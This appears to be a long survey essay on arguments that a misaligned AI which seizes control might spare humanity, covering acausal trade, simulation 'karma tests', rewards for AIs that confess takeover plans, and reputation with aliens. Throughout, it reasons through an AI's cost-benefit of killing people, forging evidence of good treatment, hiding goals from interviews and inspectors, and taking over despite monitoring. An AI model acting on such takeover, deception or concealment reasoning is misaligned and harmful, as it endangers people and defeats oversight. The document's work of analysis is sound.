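Wei Dai worries that a misaligned AI could compete with kinder civilizations to take over AIs elsewhere that may be easy to manipulate without any causal contact. He thinks most of the good or harm a civilization does could come from its influence elsewhere, since our universe may be a small part of what exists. The harm a misaligned AI did this way might far outweigh any good that trade led it to do here, including sparing Earth.

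The participant who guessed 10 percent doubted that anyone extorts more than 5 percent of usable resources, so he thought competition for those resources mattered less than gains from trade. He also pointed out that a small universe gives its owner little influence elsewhere, because others care less about what happens in it.

### Ten planets for leaving people alone

If a human payer wins the bidding, how the AI treats people depends on what the payer has asked for. Under Matolcsi's test, it would leave them free on Earth, where another generation could grow up and have children. He doesn't ask it to give them the best possible lives. He thinks the AI can work out what he would reward, much as it learned in training which answers people liked.

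He would give ten planets for this, reduced in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give two if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give two if it destroyed everyone's bodies but scanned their brains and ran their minds in a virtual world, as long as his superintelligent advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like ours. He would give another ten for improvements that he approves of in the future and that the people on Earth don't really mind, such as ending animal suffering without bothering humans much.

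The table shows how much the AI gains from each choice compared with killing everyone and taking Earth. It assumes that the branches have equal measure and that payment is certain, and it ignores any delay.

| What the AI does | Planets received | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free on Earth | 10 | 9 |
| Kills 30 percent, leaves the rest free | 7 | 6 |
| Kills 90 percent, leaves the rest free | 2 | 1 |
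| Scans everyone, kills their bodies, runs the scans and uses Earth | 2 | 2 |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 |

Once an AI has killed 80 percent of people, it loses nothing by killing more, as long as a population survives. Matolcsi doesn't say whether the payers would also give two planets for scans of the survivors alone. If they did, an AI that had killed more than 70 percent of people would do better to scan the rest and take Earth. To protect the last few hundred million people, the payers would have to offer less for scans or more for survivors.

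Delay makes scanning more attractive still. Suppose that leaving people on Earth delays the AI's expansion, scanning them doesn't, and payers raise all their offers in the same proportion to compensate. The AI then gets the full payment if it leaves people alone and a fifth of it if it scans them. It will leave them alone only if the other four-fifths is more than it loses from the delay, so the full payment must be more than 1.25 times that loss.

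Matolcsi concedes that these deductions would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. If the AI destroyed the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population, Matolcsi would deduct 0.4 of a planet. By Ord's estimates, that is about 2.5 × 10^-28 of the matter within the AI's reach, so the attack would be worthwhile if it raised the AI's chance of winning by more than one in 4 × 10^27.

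A harsher schedule would hardly help. If the whole offer were a hundred-millionth of a universe and the AI would lose all of it for killing one person, it would still kill whenever that raised its chance of winning by more than one in 100 million.

Moving everyone off Earth falls between leaving people alone and scanning them, and Matolcsi's schedule sets no price for it. The commenter who proposed a space station suggested that the AI could compensate the people aboard with happiness and immortality. In his version, the AI would eventually give humans a small share of everything it owned, which need not slow its start.

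### Minds in storage

Soares expects sales to aliens in our own universe to matter more than any bargain with distant humans. A spacefaring civilization that met an AI could offer it a star for copies of the people who built it. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to keep copies. Unlike a good reputation, a sale requires only a buyer and doesn't depend on how aliens judge the AI's conduct. The AI doesn't have to reason about other branches, so even one that follows CDT might agree.

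This follows from his point that simulators needn't hide from a nearby AI. If they do hide, wait until the AI has given its makers one star, and then reward it with two, the simulators lose two stars, the AI gains one overall, and the makers have one. The result is the same if the simulators openly buy the makers from the AI for one star and give them another to live on.

The AI might have to wait a long time for alien customers. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away. If so, and if both sides travel at close to the speed of light, they will meet no sooner than about 50 million years from now. Until then the AI would have to store the scans, or run them for reasons of its own.

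Aliens might buy humans out of kindness, because they had agreed to rescue species like ours, or for purposes that humans would hate. Even kind aliens could misjudge what humans need. For example, they might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive. Soares's top suggestion is to expect "oblivion" after an intelligence explosion. For those who insist on expecting something else, he suggests something weird.

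Greenblatt considered whether some aliens might outbid everyone else by giving up a huge part of their resources to perform rituals on the original humans. He was sceptical, and noted that bidders for scanned minds needn't compete, since the AI can copy scans freely. He thinks that after the scanning, running the minds in a reasonable way would take far less than 10^-25 of the universe. By Ord's figures, that fraction is about 170 times Earth's mass.

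So a friendly buyer can get a copy without making the highest offer, but that purchase doesn't prevent other sales. The AI could sell one copy of a woman to people who give her a garden and another to aliens who want her for a ritual. To prevent the other sales, the friendly buyer would have to pay the AI at least as much as it expects to get from all its other customers. Earth is different because there is only one, and an AI can't leave people free on it while using it for something else.

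The AI's trading partners could also bargain over how it treats the minds it keeps. Another commenter imagined an AI that tortures simulated humans for thousands of years to learn about them. The AI could change its simulations so that nobody suffered and still learn almost as much. Because it would give up so little, it might agree to this in exchange for a single planet. The commenter contrasted this with bargaining over something both sides want equally, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

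### Rescue without the AI

If scans and simulations are good enough, payers might not need the AI. They could run the rescue simulations that Soares suggested for members of the insurance pool, and let the people they recreate go on living. One commenter proposed doing this for anyone. An aligned AI would simulate many possible worlds, find people about to be killed, take them out of those worlds and give them somewhere to live.

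Rescue simulations differ from a deal in where people survive. Suppose humans succeed in branches with 1 percent of the measure and, without a deal, AIs kill everyone in the other 99 percent. A deal would keep people alive in the AIs' branches too, so humans would survive in every branch. Rescue simulations would run in the successful branches, and no humans would survive in the AIs' branches.

If every copy within a branch counts equally, running more simulations can make up the difference. If each successful branch runs 99 simulations of a lost Earth, the simulated people have a total weight of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, as much as the people who died. But extra simulations don't change the share of branches in which humans are alive, which stays at 1 percent, so they don't help if that share is what matters. The simulators also have to guess who died. If Soares had been right about 50 bits of leftover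 entropy, only about one attempt in 10^15 would produce people who had really lived in more than a negligible share of branches, and the others would produce plausible strangers.

On the ordinary view of death, a woman killed by the AI is dead, and the payers have created someone else with her memories. On the view that she is whoever carries her memories forward, she wakes up in the simulation. Matolcsi leans towards the second view when he counts people in other branches who will have his memories as himself. But he gives a lot of weight to the conservative parts of his morality, so he would pay only two planets for a virtual population, compared with ten for people left physically alive. He sees some value in a rescue simulation, but it wouldn't keep the promise he wants to make to his friends and their children.

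Soares adds that if distant simulations don't feel real or relevant to you, they may not feel so to the AI either. This argument is weaker than it looks, since the AI has to care about the paperclips its trading partners make, not about the people it spares. It will do whatever the partners require to get those paperclips. They will insist on living people unless they count rescue simulations as success, in which case they will run the simulations themselves.

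### Sparing humans by lottery

Soares also warns that an AI which hears about the insurance might use quantum coin tosses to spare humanity in only a tiny fraction of its branches. Whether this benefits the AI depends on the terms of the reward. Suppose its trading partners make ten planets of paperclips as long as humans survive in at least one branch where the AI won, and all branches have equal measure. An AI that spares humans in every branch gains a net nine planets on average, while one that spares them in a billionth of its branches gains almost ten.

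Matolcsi's test avoids this, because the simulators reward each copy for what it does. A copy that spares humans only if its coin flips come up a certain way gets its ten planets only in those cases. If the AI gains anything overall by sparing humans, it does best to spare them every time.

A lottery can help those who can't offer enough to have humans spared in every branch. If they can offer each AI a billionth of a universe and sparing humans loses it a hundred-millionth, they can ask it to spare humans in slightly less than a tenth of its branches. An offer of ten planets for a year's delay would be enough to have humans spared in about one branch in 3 × 10^16, roughly the odds of 55 coin flips all landing heads.

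Surviving in one branch in ten would matter to people who otherwise faced certain death, just as an operation that saves one patient in ten matters to someone who will die without it. The smaller fraction is hard to describe as survival. If surviving somewhere were enough, people would hardly need a deal, since many-worlds probably already contains equally thin branches where they survive by luck. Soares compares surviving in so few branches to waking up in a rescue simulation after a car crash. He would instead expect to wake up injured, if he woke up at all.

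## Human promises to treat misaligned AIs well

In the branches where humans keep control of Earth, they may end up with an AI that tried to take over and failed. They could delete it, or they could keep it running and give it a little of what it wanted, such as ten planets to turn into paperclips. According to the reciprocal version of the argument for mercy, this generosity helps the humans in branches where the AI won. The generosity may be evidence that winners in general treat losers well, or the winning AIs may predict it and respond to it.

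In Matolcsi's trade, successful humans reward an AI for sparing people. Here they treat a failed AI well and hope that victorious AIs do the same for the humans they defeated. This gets around one of Soares's objections, that humans can't tell whether the AI in another branch wanted paperclips or gold obelisks. People who hold a failed AI can study its goals or ask it about them. If failed AIs want paperclips about as often as victorious ones do, the mix of gifts matches the mix of things the winners want, much as it does with Matolcsi's quantum wheel. The match could be poor, because the AIs that win may differ from the ones that fail.

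In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs humans could reasonably let inherit the world, even if those AIs don't want what humans want. His test is whether you would rather give the AI the universe than accept a 10 percent risk of extinction. One example he considered is a civilization that evolves inside a simulation. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his remark that many people strongly feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, though he rejected this as a general rule.

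Christiano's question is about handing over everything, but his answer also affects how much humans would lose by making the small gifts in the reciprocal argument. If the AI has a life worth living, the planets it receives aren't wasted, so even a total utilitarian loses less by giving them away.

### What generosity is evidence of

Suppose, as before, that human success has a measure of 0.2 and the AI's victory 0.8, and that humans value Earth's survival at thirty planets in branches where the AI wins. If humans give ten planets to a captured AI, they lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets, weighted by measure. If every victorious AI spared its humans, they would gain 0.8 × 30 = 24. The gift is worthwhile if it raises the probability that a victorious AI spares humanity by more than about 8 percentage points. For a gift of one planet, the threshold is less than one point.

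Human generosity toward a misaligned AI may raise the probability that a victorious AI would spare humanity, depending on why humans are generous. If they spare the AI out of kindness, their choice reveals little about a paperclip maximizer. But they might spare it because they have concluded that winners should follow the policy losers would want. Their choice would then be evidence about other agents who reason the same way, possibly including a victorious AI.

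Rewarding every captured AI makes sense if the link between humans and the AI is similar reasoning. If the AI instead responds to predictions of what humans will do, humans should reward a captured AI only if they work out that it would have let people live had it won. An AI that expected the reward either way would gain no reason to spare them.

In evidential cooperation, agents serve one another's values because they reason alike. This gives humans a reason to put some weight on the values of every distant agent that cooperates for the same reason, including AIs that defeated their makers. The captured AI is then mainly useful as a sample of what such AIs want. If many of the cooperating AIs want paperclips, humans should make some paperclips, even if their own AI wanted something else. The argument gives humans no reason to help AIs whose choices aren't linked to theirs. These might include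 AIs that training had turned toward causal decision theory (CDT), as it did Kimi K2.6.

### Paying an AI not to try

Good treatment can also lead present-day AIs to cooperate through ordinary cause and effect. *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* (2026) imagines that humanity can either keep the solar system and a dozen more stars for certain, or gamble on winning the whole universe and go extinct if it loses. Someone who only maximizes expected resources should gamble even when the chance of winning is tiny. The author was unsure about gambling even with a 50 percent chance of winning, and suspected that many people feel the same.

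An AI considering a takeover faces a similar choice. According to the post, its decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, how bad its life would be if it didn't try, and how willing it is to take risks. Safety researchers already try to make catching it more likely by monitoring AIs and studying their internals. Humans could also improve the AI's life under their control. If it confessed a risky takeover plan instead of attempting it, they could reward it with something it values.

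The table shows how high the AI's chance of victory must be before it prefers to gamble, assuming that failure leaves it with nothing. The table uses 10^22 stars for the reachable universe, which is within Ord's range.

| What humans offer | AI with linear returns | AI whose satisfaction grows with the square root of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 13 stars | 1.3 × 10^-21 | about 4 in 100 billion |
| A hundred-millionth of the universe | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
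| 1 percent of the universe | 1 percent | 10 percent |

A dozen extra stars would deter neither of these AIs. They might deter one that, like the author, considers losing everything close to infinitely bad and billions of galaxies not much better than a few stars. Nobody knows which kind training will produce, and the post recommends studying how current models handle risk.

The humans in this deal have to keep their word after the AI has given up its advantage. Once it has confessed, it can't punish them for switching it off, so it is in the same position as the defeated humans in the paperclip case. But humans have an ordinary reason to keep their promise, because later AIs can see what happened to earlier ones. The post argues for treating today's models well for the same reason, since more capable systems may then expect similar treatment if they cooperate.

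An AI's promises are less useful than human ones. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no human-like sense of honor and that nobody could punish it for breaking its word. If that is right, humans should reward an AI for things it has already done, such as revealing its plan, and not rely on its promises about what it will do once it is more powerful.

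Some of this is already happening. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes one request from an interview, to help users who had grown attached to a retiring model. Anthropic added advice on adapting to new model personas to its support pages. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, works with Anthropic on interviewing Claude about its preferences.

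Keeping an AI's weights is a modest promise that makes larger ones possible, because a future civilization can't compensate an AI whose weights have been deleted. Matolcsi's plan to revive simulated AIs that let humans align them also depends on keeping the weights. He thinks AIs that work for us should receive planets or even percentages of the universe if things go well.

The interviews may be unreliable. The same article raises the possibility that questioning a model trained to behave like a helpful assistant is like a pastry chef asking his croissant if it's flaky. A promise based on the model's answers may satisfy preferences that training instilled but miss any goals the model conceals, which are the ones that matter for a takeover.

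In the talk *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare*, Eleos co-founder Finlinson (2025) called for both controlling misaligned AIs and cooperating with them. *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* warns that some attempts at kindness could backfire. It objects that Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, treats Claude's moral weight as an open question. On this view, doing so in effect tells Claude that it may be selfish and unaligned, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The objection is to what developers tell the model during training, so it doesn't count against saving weights or rewarding a confession.

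### Binding a richer self

No later AIs will enforce promises made to AIs in other branches. Matolcsi wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* partly so that a future AI would find it and see that some humans meant to keep such promises. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advised him not to commit to the scheme. In the comments, Shlegeris suggested committing only to think carefully about the argument once the danger had passed, and to carry out the plan if it still seemed good. He wrote that acausal trade could be very scary and that a needlessly strong commitment might be dangerous.

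Matolcsi agreed that blackmail was a concern, but he worried that a promise only to think about the scheme would not bind him later, when he was safer. He asked whether he could reasonably promise to carry out the scheme if no serious new downsides appeared and the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they had in 2024.

Another commenter thought that nothing anyone does today counts as a commitment, because it can't bind people after the transition to superintelligence. The commenter saw this kind of promise as one agent yelling at another to do something it doesn't want to do. If Matolcsi thinks the trade is a good idea after the transition, he doesn't need the promise, and if he doesn't, it is unclear why he would be obliged or motivated to keep it. The commenter allowed that we might keep such a promise out of moral uncertainty, because we perhaps owe something to our former selves,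 but didn't expect future people to see it that way.

Someone then asked why this commenter, who had favoured UDT, expected his later self to keep following it once it was no longer in that self's interest. He answered that if his later self followed something like UDT, it would be because that self thought it right, not because of an earlier commitment. He was also puzzled that anyone who cares only about the real world would want to bind a later self who knows more about which world is real. The reply was that the later self has different incentives, like Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached the city.

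Humans have the same problem as a victorious AI, since either would have to keep its side of the bargain after it had already won. People who doubt that their own descendants would do so should have similar doubts about the AI, unless they think it would be better than humans at keeping such bargains.

An AI can gain from the trade even if it doubts that humans will keep their promise. Suppose that humans would offer each AI a hundred-millionth of a universe, and that a year's delay would lose the AI about 2 × 10^-10 of its own universe. The AI still gains if it thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that humans will keep their word.

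The commenter who agreed with most of Matolcsi's post thought an advance commitment helps only someone who follows EDT and cares more about this universe than about others. Someone who cares equally about all universes can do their part of the trade later without committing first. A CDT agent sees no point in influencing aliens this way, and a UDT agent will already do whatever it would have committed to.

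After reading the comments, Matolcsi settled on a narrower promise. He promised that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how scary it was not to know the outcome. He will then advocate something like the plan, and use a significant fraction of his own resources on it if necessary, as long as no new reason against it has turned up and it would take only a small fraction of the conquered universe. He invited others who fear that AI will kill everyone, and who aren't strict utilitarians about the long-term future, to leave a similar vague promise or at least mark their agreement with his.

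This leaves room to back out if the trade turns out to invite blackmail, but it depends on Matolcsi later judging honestly whether a new objection is a real reason to back out or an excuse.

### Whether the strong owe the weak

A general rule that the strong protect the weak would cover both captured AIs and conquered humans. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, posted in 2025, proposes a reason for even an apparently unchallenged AI to follow it. The paper describes simulations in which the simulators could change the physics, as in an ordinary simulation, but would also remove evidence of the outside world from the logic and mathematics that the simulated minds use. An AI could then wrongly calculate that a stronger agent was unlikely to exist, because its mathematics had been altered.

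An agent in such a simulated world would believe it had absolute power. If it set aside some resources for weaker agents, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it more from the real world. The proposal is meant for cases where the AI has worked out that humans never had a chance, like someone who has already calculated the digit of pi. The AI couldn't fully trust that calculation because it might be in a simulation.

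According to the post, this would probably give the AI only a very remote possibility that it can't rule out, but that should still be enough to make it devote a billionth of the universe, or about ten trillion stars, to humans.

An AI that can't rule out a karma test also can't rule out a test that rewards the opposite behaviour, so it needs a reason to think kindness is more likely to be rewarded. Another objection is that a civilization that has already solved alignment has no use for such tests. It could run them anyway as part of an insurance policy it adopted while it was still in danger, but then the commitment problem returns. The simulators would also need to control a superintelligence's thinking well enough to falsify its logic without it noticing, which is far harder than giving it false observations of the sky.

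If the rule is sound, humans should be following it already, since they are stronger than every other species on Earth. The commenter who raised the case of crows also cited whales, elephants and Neanderthals, and argued that humans owe these species at least as much consideration as they expect from a victorious AI.

Matolcsi's reply that no crow ever wished for such a bargain is a good answer if mercy is a trade, but a weaker one if mercy is owed to the weak in general, because that rule protects them whether or not anyone wished for it. He treated concern for animals as a matter of ordinary morality and said he would be quite surprised to learn that he was in a simulation whose point was to be kind to crows. *Karma Tests* accepts that such a rule covers animals and asks readers to be kind to unfortunate people, weaker countries and weaker animals.

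How well humans meet this standard depends on what it demands. If the strong only have to set aside a tiny share of their resources for the weak, humans comply easily. A billionth of the world's yearly economic output is roughly $100,000, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife. But humans also raise and kill billions of animals a year in factory farms, so they would do badly under a rule that forbade harming the weak when the harm was easy to avoid. If human generosity toward captured AIs is evidence of how the strong behave, factory farming is too.

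Another comment under Matolcsi's post suggested that humans might be taking a test as well. If simulators reward an AI for behaving in a certain way, they probably reward others too, unless influencing those others isn't worth the resources the reward would take. People might be worth rewarding even if fish might not be. Matolcsi noted that the simulations he proposes test the AI, and he couldn't say what the simulators would expect of humans. His best guess was ordinary morality, including the golden rule. He thought people might have an extra reason to be nice to young AIs, whose descendants could be running the simulation and might care about their younger brothers, but he already believed that humans have obligations to what they create.

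## Ordinary reputation with aliens the AI may meet

Even an AI that follows CDT and cares nothing about other branches might spare humans to protect its reputation. If it spreads through space and meets another civilization, what it did to its makers is evidence of how it treats those who trust it or can't resist it.

The argument often appears only as a phrase in a longer list. Greenblatt's notes on takeover deaths for Redwood Research give "causal trade with aliens that the AI ends up encountering" as one reason an AI might keep humans alive. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI indifferent to humans would use their planet for something else. A commenter objected that this left out "uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond".

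Greenblatt has in mind aliens who would compensate the AI for sparing humans, so they must want humans to live. The AI's reputation could matter even to aliens with no interest in humans, because they might still want a neighbour that doesn't kill its partners.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) gives a broader version. The cosmic host is the set of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, since any of several conditions would be enough to produce one, such as an infinite universe or our living in a simulation. Its members may share norms because advanced civilizations come to want similar things, because they meet and bargain, or because they predict each other's choices.

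Bostrom also gives a selfish, causal reason to follow the cosmic host's norms before anyone can enforce them. A civilization outside the host's control today may come under it later, for example by meeting more advanced aliens.

Bostrom recommends that humans build a superintelligence that is modest, lawful and cooperative. He doesn't claim that the host's norms would protect a species that its own AI had defeated. Those norms might give every civilization one vote, or they might give more votes to the powerful, which would leave defeated humans with almost none. He also considers the possibility that the host consists mostly of misaligned AIs. If alignment failures usually produced the same goal, these AIs might prefer that humans fail at alignment too.

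*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions how much Bostrom has to assume: that aliens are rational, can coordinate over vast distances and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos, and that a superintelligence could discover those preferences. The argument from reputation doesn't need most of these assumptions, because one alien neighbour is enough if it reasons about whom to trust.

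### What mercy would signal

In economics, a signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality. It works only if the act is harder for those who lack the quality. For example, passing a hard exam signals ability because less able people are less likely to pass.

Suppose some AIs keep their promises even when they could gain by breaking them, and others are opportunists. Let *c* be what an AI gives up by sparing humans, and let *T* be what it expects to gain from the extra trust. Mercy distinguishes the two kinds only if

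*T*(honest) > *c* > *T*(opportunist)

An opportunist gains at least as much from being trusted as an honest AI does, and it can also betray its partner. So whenever mercy is worthwhile for the honest AI, it is probably worthwhile for the opportunist too. Both then spare their makers, and aliens who find the makers alive can't tell which kind of AI they have met.

If nearly every AI spares its makers, aliens have reason to distrust the rare one that doesn't, which gives every AI a reason to spare its own. But a convention in which nearly every AI kills its makers is just as stable, because aliens would draw no conclusion from the killing and no AI would gain by sparing its makers. An AI on Earth would have to guess which convention its neighbours follow before it has met any of them.

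However, sparing humanity could show aliens that the AI is patient. An AI that won't accept a year's delay will kill its makers whatever aliens think, and it is also likely to break a long agreement for a quick gain. Aliens would have good reason not to make agreements with it.

Sparing humanity could also show aliens how much an AI must stand to gain before it betrays others. Taking over Earth is a betrayal, so aliens will know that the AI turns on its partners when the gain is a universe. If it then killed eight billion helpless people to gain less than another billionth of a universe, they would know that it betrays others even for a tiny gain. This matters most to aliens who expect to be weaker than the AI at some point, because those who are sure of being stronger can rely on force.

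### What the aliens could find out

By the time the AI meets aliens, Earth will be deep inside its territory. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that civilizations may be able to verify only what happens at the boundary between them. The AI controls everything inside its territory, including the archives, and can forge any of it.

The AI can't call back the light that left Earth during the takeover, which travels slightly ahead of its fastest probes. Aliens who meet the AI 50 million light years from Earth could already be receiving that light. They would need mirrors spread over tens of millions of kilometres to see Earth as more than a dot. They might then be able to tell whether the AI had boiled the oceans or taken the planet apart, but not whether humans were free.

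The AI could fake good treatment of humans with the fewest resources by scanning everyone, killing them, and building a population from the scans if aliens ever ask. These people could sincerely testify that the AI had treated them well. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as scans might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared only about its reputation would choose whichever option convinced the aliens with fewer resources.

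Aliens could insist on evidence that is hard to fake, such as an Earth with an unbroken physical history. The AI would have to decide at the beginning whether to preserve that history, without knowing how well the aliens it later meets can detect a fake. Whether to risk being caught depends on how much a good reputation is worth to it.

### A worked case

Suppose, using invented figures, that if the AI meets aliens, there is a 1 percent chance that they can learn what it did on Earth and take it into account. If they do, having spared humans makes them 10 percentage points more likely to trust it. Their trust is worth 0.1 percent of everything the AI owns, because it can trade more and use fewer resources to guard its borders. Multiplying these figures gives an expected gain from sparing humans of one millionth of what the AI owns.

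The size of the AI's territory depends on how far away the aliens are. The table assumes that aliens live in every direction, set out at the same time as the AI and, like it, travel at nearly the speed of light. It uses Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies and assumes that sparing humans delays the AI by a year.

| Distance to nearest aliens | Years until they meet | Galaxies the AI gets | Galaxies lost to delay | Galaxies gained from reputation |
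|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million light years | 50 million | 560 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 |
| 1 billion light years | 500 million | 560,000 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| 10 billion light years | 6 billion | 560 million | 0.2 | 560 |
| None within reach | never | 20 billion | 3 | 0 |

In every row where the AI has neighbours, it gains more by waiting than it loses. But the AI doesn't know which row it is in, and if it has linear returns, it will care most about the rows with the most galaxies. If it thinks the first, second and fourth rows are equally likely and rules out the third, it expects to gain about 0.2 galaxies by waiting and lose 1. It takes Earth, because it loses so much by waiting if it is alone.

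A small chance of distant neighbours reverses this. If all four rows are equally likely, the expected gain is 140 galaxies and the expected loss is 0.8. The third row alone is enough if its probability is above about 0.5 percent. If trust mainly reduces the need to guard borders, it may be worth a smaller share of a large territory, because volume grows faster than surface area. If that share is 0.01 percent in the third row, the gain there falls to 56 galaxies, and the row's probability must be above about 5 percent for it to be enough alone.

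The loss may also be smaller than assumed. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, and Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be shorter. With a one-month delay, the losses in the table would be one-twelfth as large.

Soares argued in the same post that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence, which would add to the loss. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human. They would use little energy compared with keeping the humans alive.

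With all four rows equally likely, the forgery saves the AI 0.8 galaxies and puts 140 galaxies at risk. If getting caught would cause no other loss, the AI should forge the evidence only when the chance of being caught is below about 0.6 percent. It might be that confident of escaping detection if its inspectors can see only what it shows them.

### Meetings that come late or never

If the nearest aliens are more than about 33 billion light years away and set out when the AI does, the two never meet, because the expansion of space keeps them apart.

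A late meeting isn't a problem for an AI that values the distant future as much as the present. Late meetings even look better in the table, because the AI owns more by then. But an AI that discounts the future by one part in a billion each year would value a gain six billion years away about 1/400 as much as the same gain today.

The AI might also search the sky, find nobody, and become convinced that it is alone, which would remove its reason to protect its reputation. Bostrom similarly suggests that humans' selfish reasons to follow the norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilization would no longer have. But by then the delay from sparing humanity would be over, and the AI could gain little more than Earth's matter and some sunlight by killing the survivors. Even a remote chance that it had missed someone might be enough reason to spare them.

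### Who the neighbours might be

Not all aliens will be looking for partners. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes several kinds that wouldn't, including civilizations that hide for fear of attack and others that lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. Dormant aliens would have little interest in the AI's past and would mainly try to keep it out of their territory.

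On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes quiet aliens from "grabby" ones, which expand and transform what they take, as people turn forests into farmland. An AI is most likely to meet the grabby kind, and they may have destroyed many inhabited planets themselves. But they could spare a few planets without falling behind, so their success doesn't show that they are merciless.

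Many of the neighbours may be misaligned AIs that killed their own makers. Such an AI knows from its own case that an agent can kill its makers once they are powerless and still keep agreements with neighbouring civilizations that can retaliate. It therefore has little reason to hold the same history against anyone else. This would favour the convention in which nobody gains by sparing anyone.

Aliens who wanted to reward mercy for its own sake would have to be unusual too. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that they would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. This objection weakens the case for compensation more than the case for reputation, though the case for reputation still requires some neighbours who see the killing as a bad sign.

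### Reading the AI's mind

Aliens may not need to know the AI's history if they can inspect its design. *Niceness is unnatural* lists several traits that could have given our ancestors the benefits of kindness without making them kind, including a history of honesty and being "cognitively legible", meaning that others can see how one thinks. An AI could kill everyone on Earth, spend 50 million years rewriting itself into a reliable partner, and then let the aliens check its code. A CDT agent has a strong incentive to make this change before it meets them.

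However, aliens who inspect the AI at the frontier may see only the part of it that is there. They would also have to be sure that a mature superintelligence had hidden nothing, so Soares's point about AIs that only look readable applies here too. The AI's past behaviour matters more when aliens have less reason to trust the inspection.

Aliens might also punish the AI for what it did, whatever its current design, to discourage others from doing the same. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that people evolved moral feelings partly because hunter-gatherers banded together and killed those who murdered and stole. He notes that any one person is close to others in strength and greatly outnumbered by them. Civilizations could discipline an AI this way only if they were also comparable in strength and could act together, which is difficult when messages take millions of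 years. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that such long delays may make each encounter effectively a one-off. Aliens then couldn't rely on future dealings to keep the AI honest, so they would have to judge it by what it has done to others.

### What changes without acausal trade

The table compares what the two arguments need, using the six premises of the acausal version.

| Premise | Trade with distant payers | Reputation with aliens |
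|---|---|---|
| Keeping the bargain after winning | AI must follow a theory on which this is rational | AI acts for a future gain, so CDT is enough |
| Linked choices | Each side predicts the other across branches | Aliens learn what the AI did |
| Willing partners | Must have enough measure | Must be within reach and care about its record |
| Something the AI values | Payer has to know its goals | AI gains safety and resources it can use itself |
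| Gain exceeds loss | Depends on measure and generosity | Depends on distance, patience and the value of trust |
| The result is human survival | Payer sets the terms | Aliens may accept scans or a forgery |

The reputation argument avoids the disputes over updateless reasoning, thin branches and unknown goals, but it requires aliens who can reconstruct ancient events, an AI patient enough to care what they think, and a convention of judging AIs badly for killing their makers. It also gives no one a reason to specify how humans should live, whereas the trading partners in Matolcsi's proposal would offer more for people left free on Earth than for people kept only as scans.

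An AI could respond to both acausal and reputational reasons, and some proposals combine them. *Message to Any Future AI* describes a "great universal deal" among humans, AIs and any other future intelligence, including aliens and the owners of simulations. It calls this deal acausal, but an AI that later met some of those aliens would also have to consider its ordinary reputation with them.

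## How the dispute moved and what probabilities its parties give

In 2022 Soares published *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argues against the hope that game theory would lead an AI to leave humanity a few stars. He cited a tweet by Will Eden as a recent example of that hope.

A reader then asked in the comments about neighbouring branches where humans succeed at alignment. The reader thought these branches should have at least roughly comparable weight to those where humans fail, so trade could be possible. The survivors in those branches, rather than the people defeated by the AI, would then offer it something in return for sparing humanity. Soares doubted that there were enough such branches, that the survivors would know what to offer, and that they would want to offer it. Matolcsi read him as also grudgingly allowing that the trade might work. Soares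 did not change the post, which remained the best-known treatment of the subject.

### From kindness back to trade

In 2023 Soares published *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly in answer to the essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*. In the comments, Christiano agreed that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99. He guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans, so even a little concern for them might be enough to save them. Soares added a note at the top of the post limiting its argument to an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity. He acknowledged that anyone who expects everyone to die also needs an argument that AIs won't care about people at all. The two still disagreed about whether a misaligned AI would care a little.

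Yudkowsky returned to the question in September 2024 with *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. On 24 September a LessWrong user posted *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, because they felt the earlier exchanges were unresolved and thought the comments under Yudkowsky's essay would probably go over the basics again.

Within the week, Matolcsi published *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The post is about what an AI would do in return for something it wants, even if it cared nothing for humans. Matolcsi thought an AI might well have a small amount of natural kindness, but he left this out because Christiano had already argued for it in detail.

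In his first reply, Soares misread Matolcsi's proposal as requiring the AI to give up its whole universe, and he showed that this would be a bad deal. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet. Soares apologized and agreed that the deal would then be worthwhile for the AI if its trading partners existed, but he gave other reasons to think they would be too few or would be outbid.

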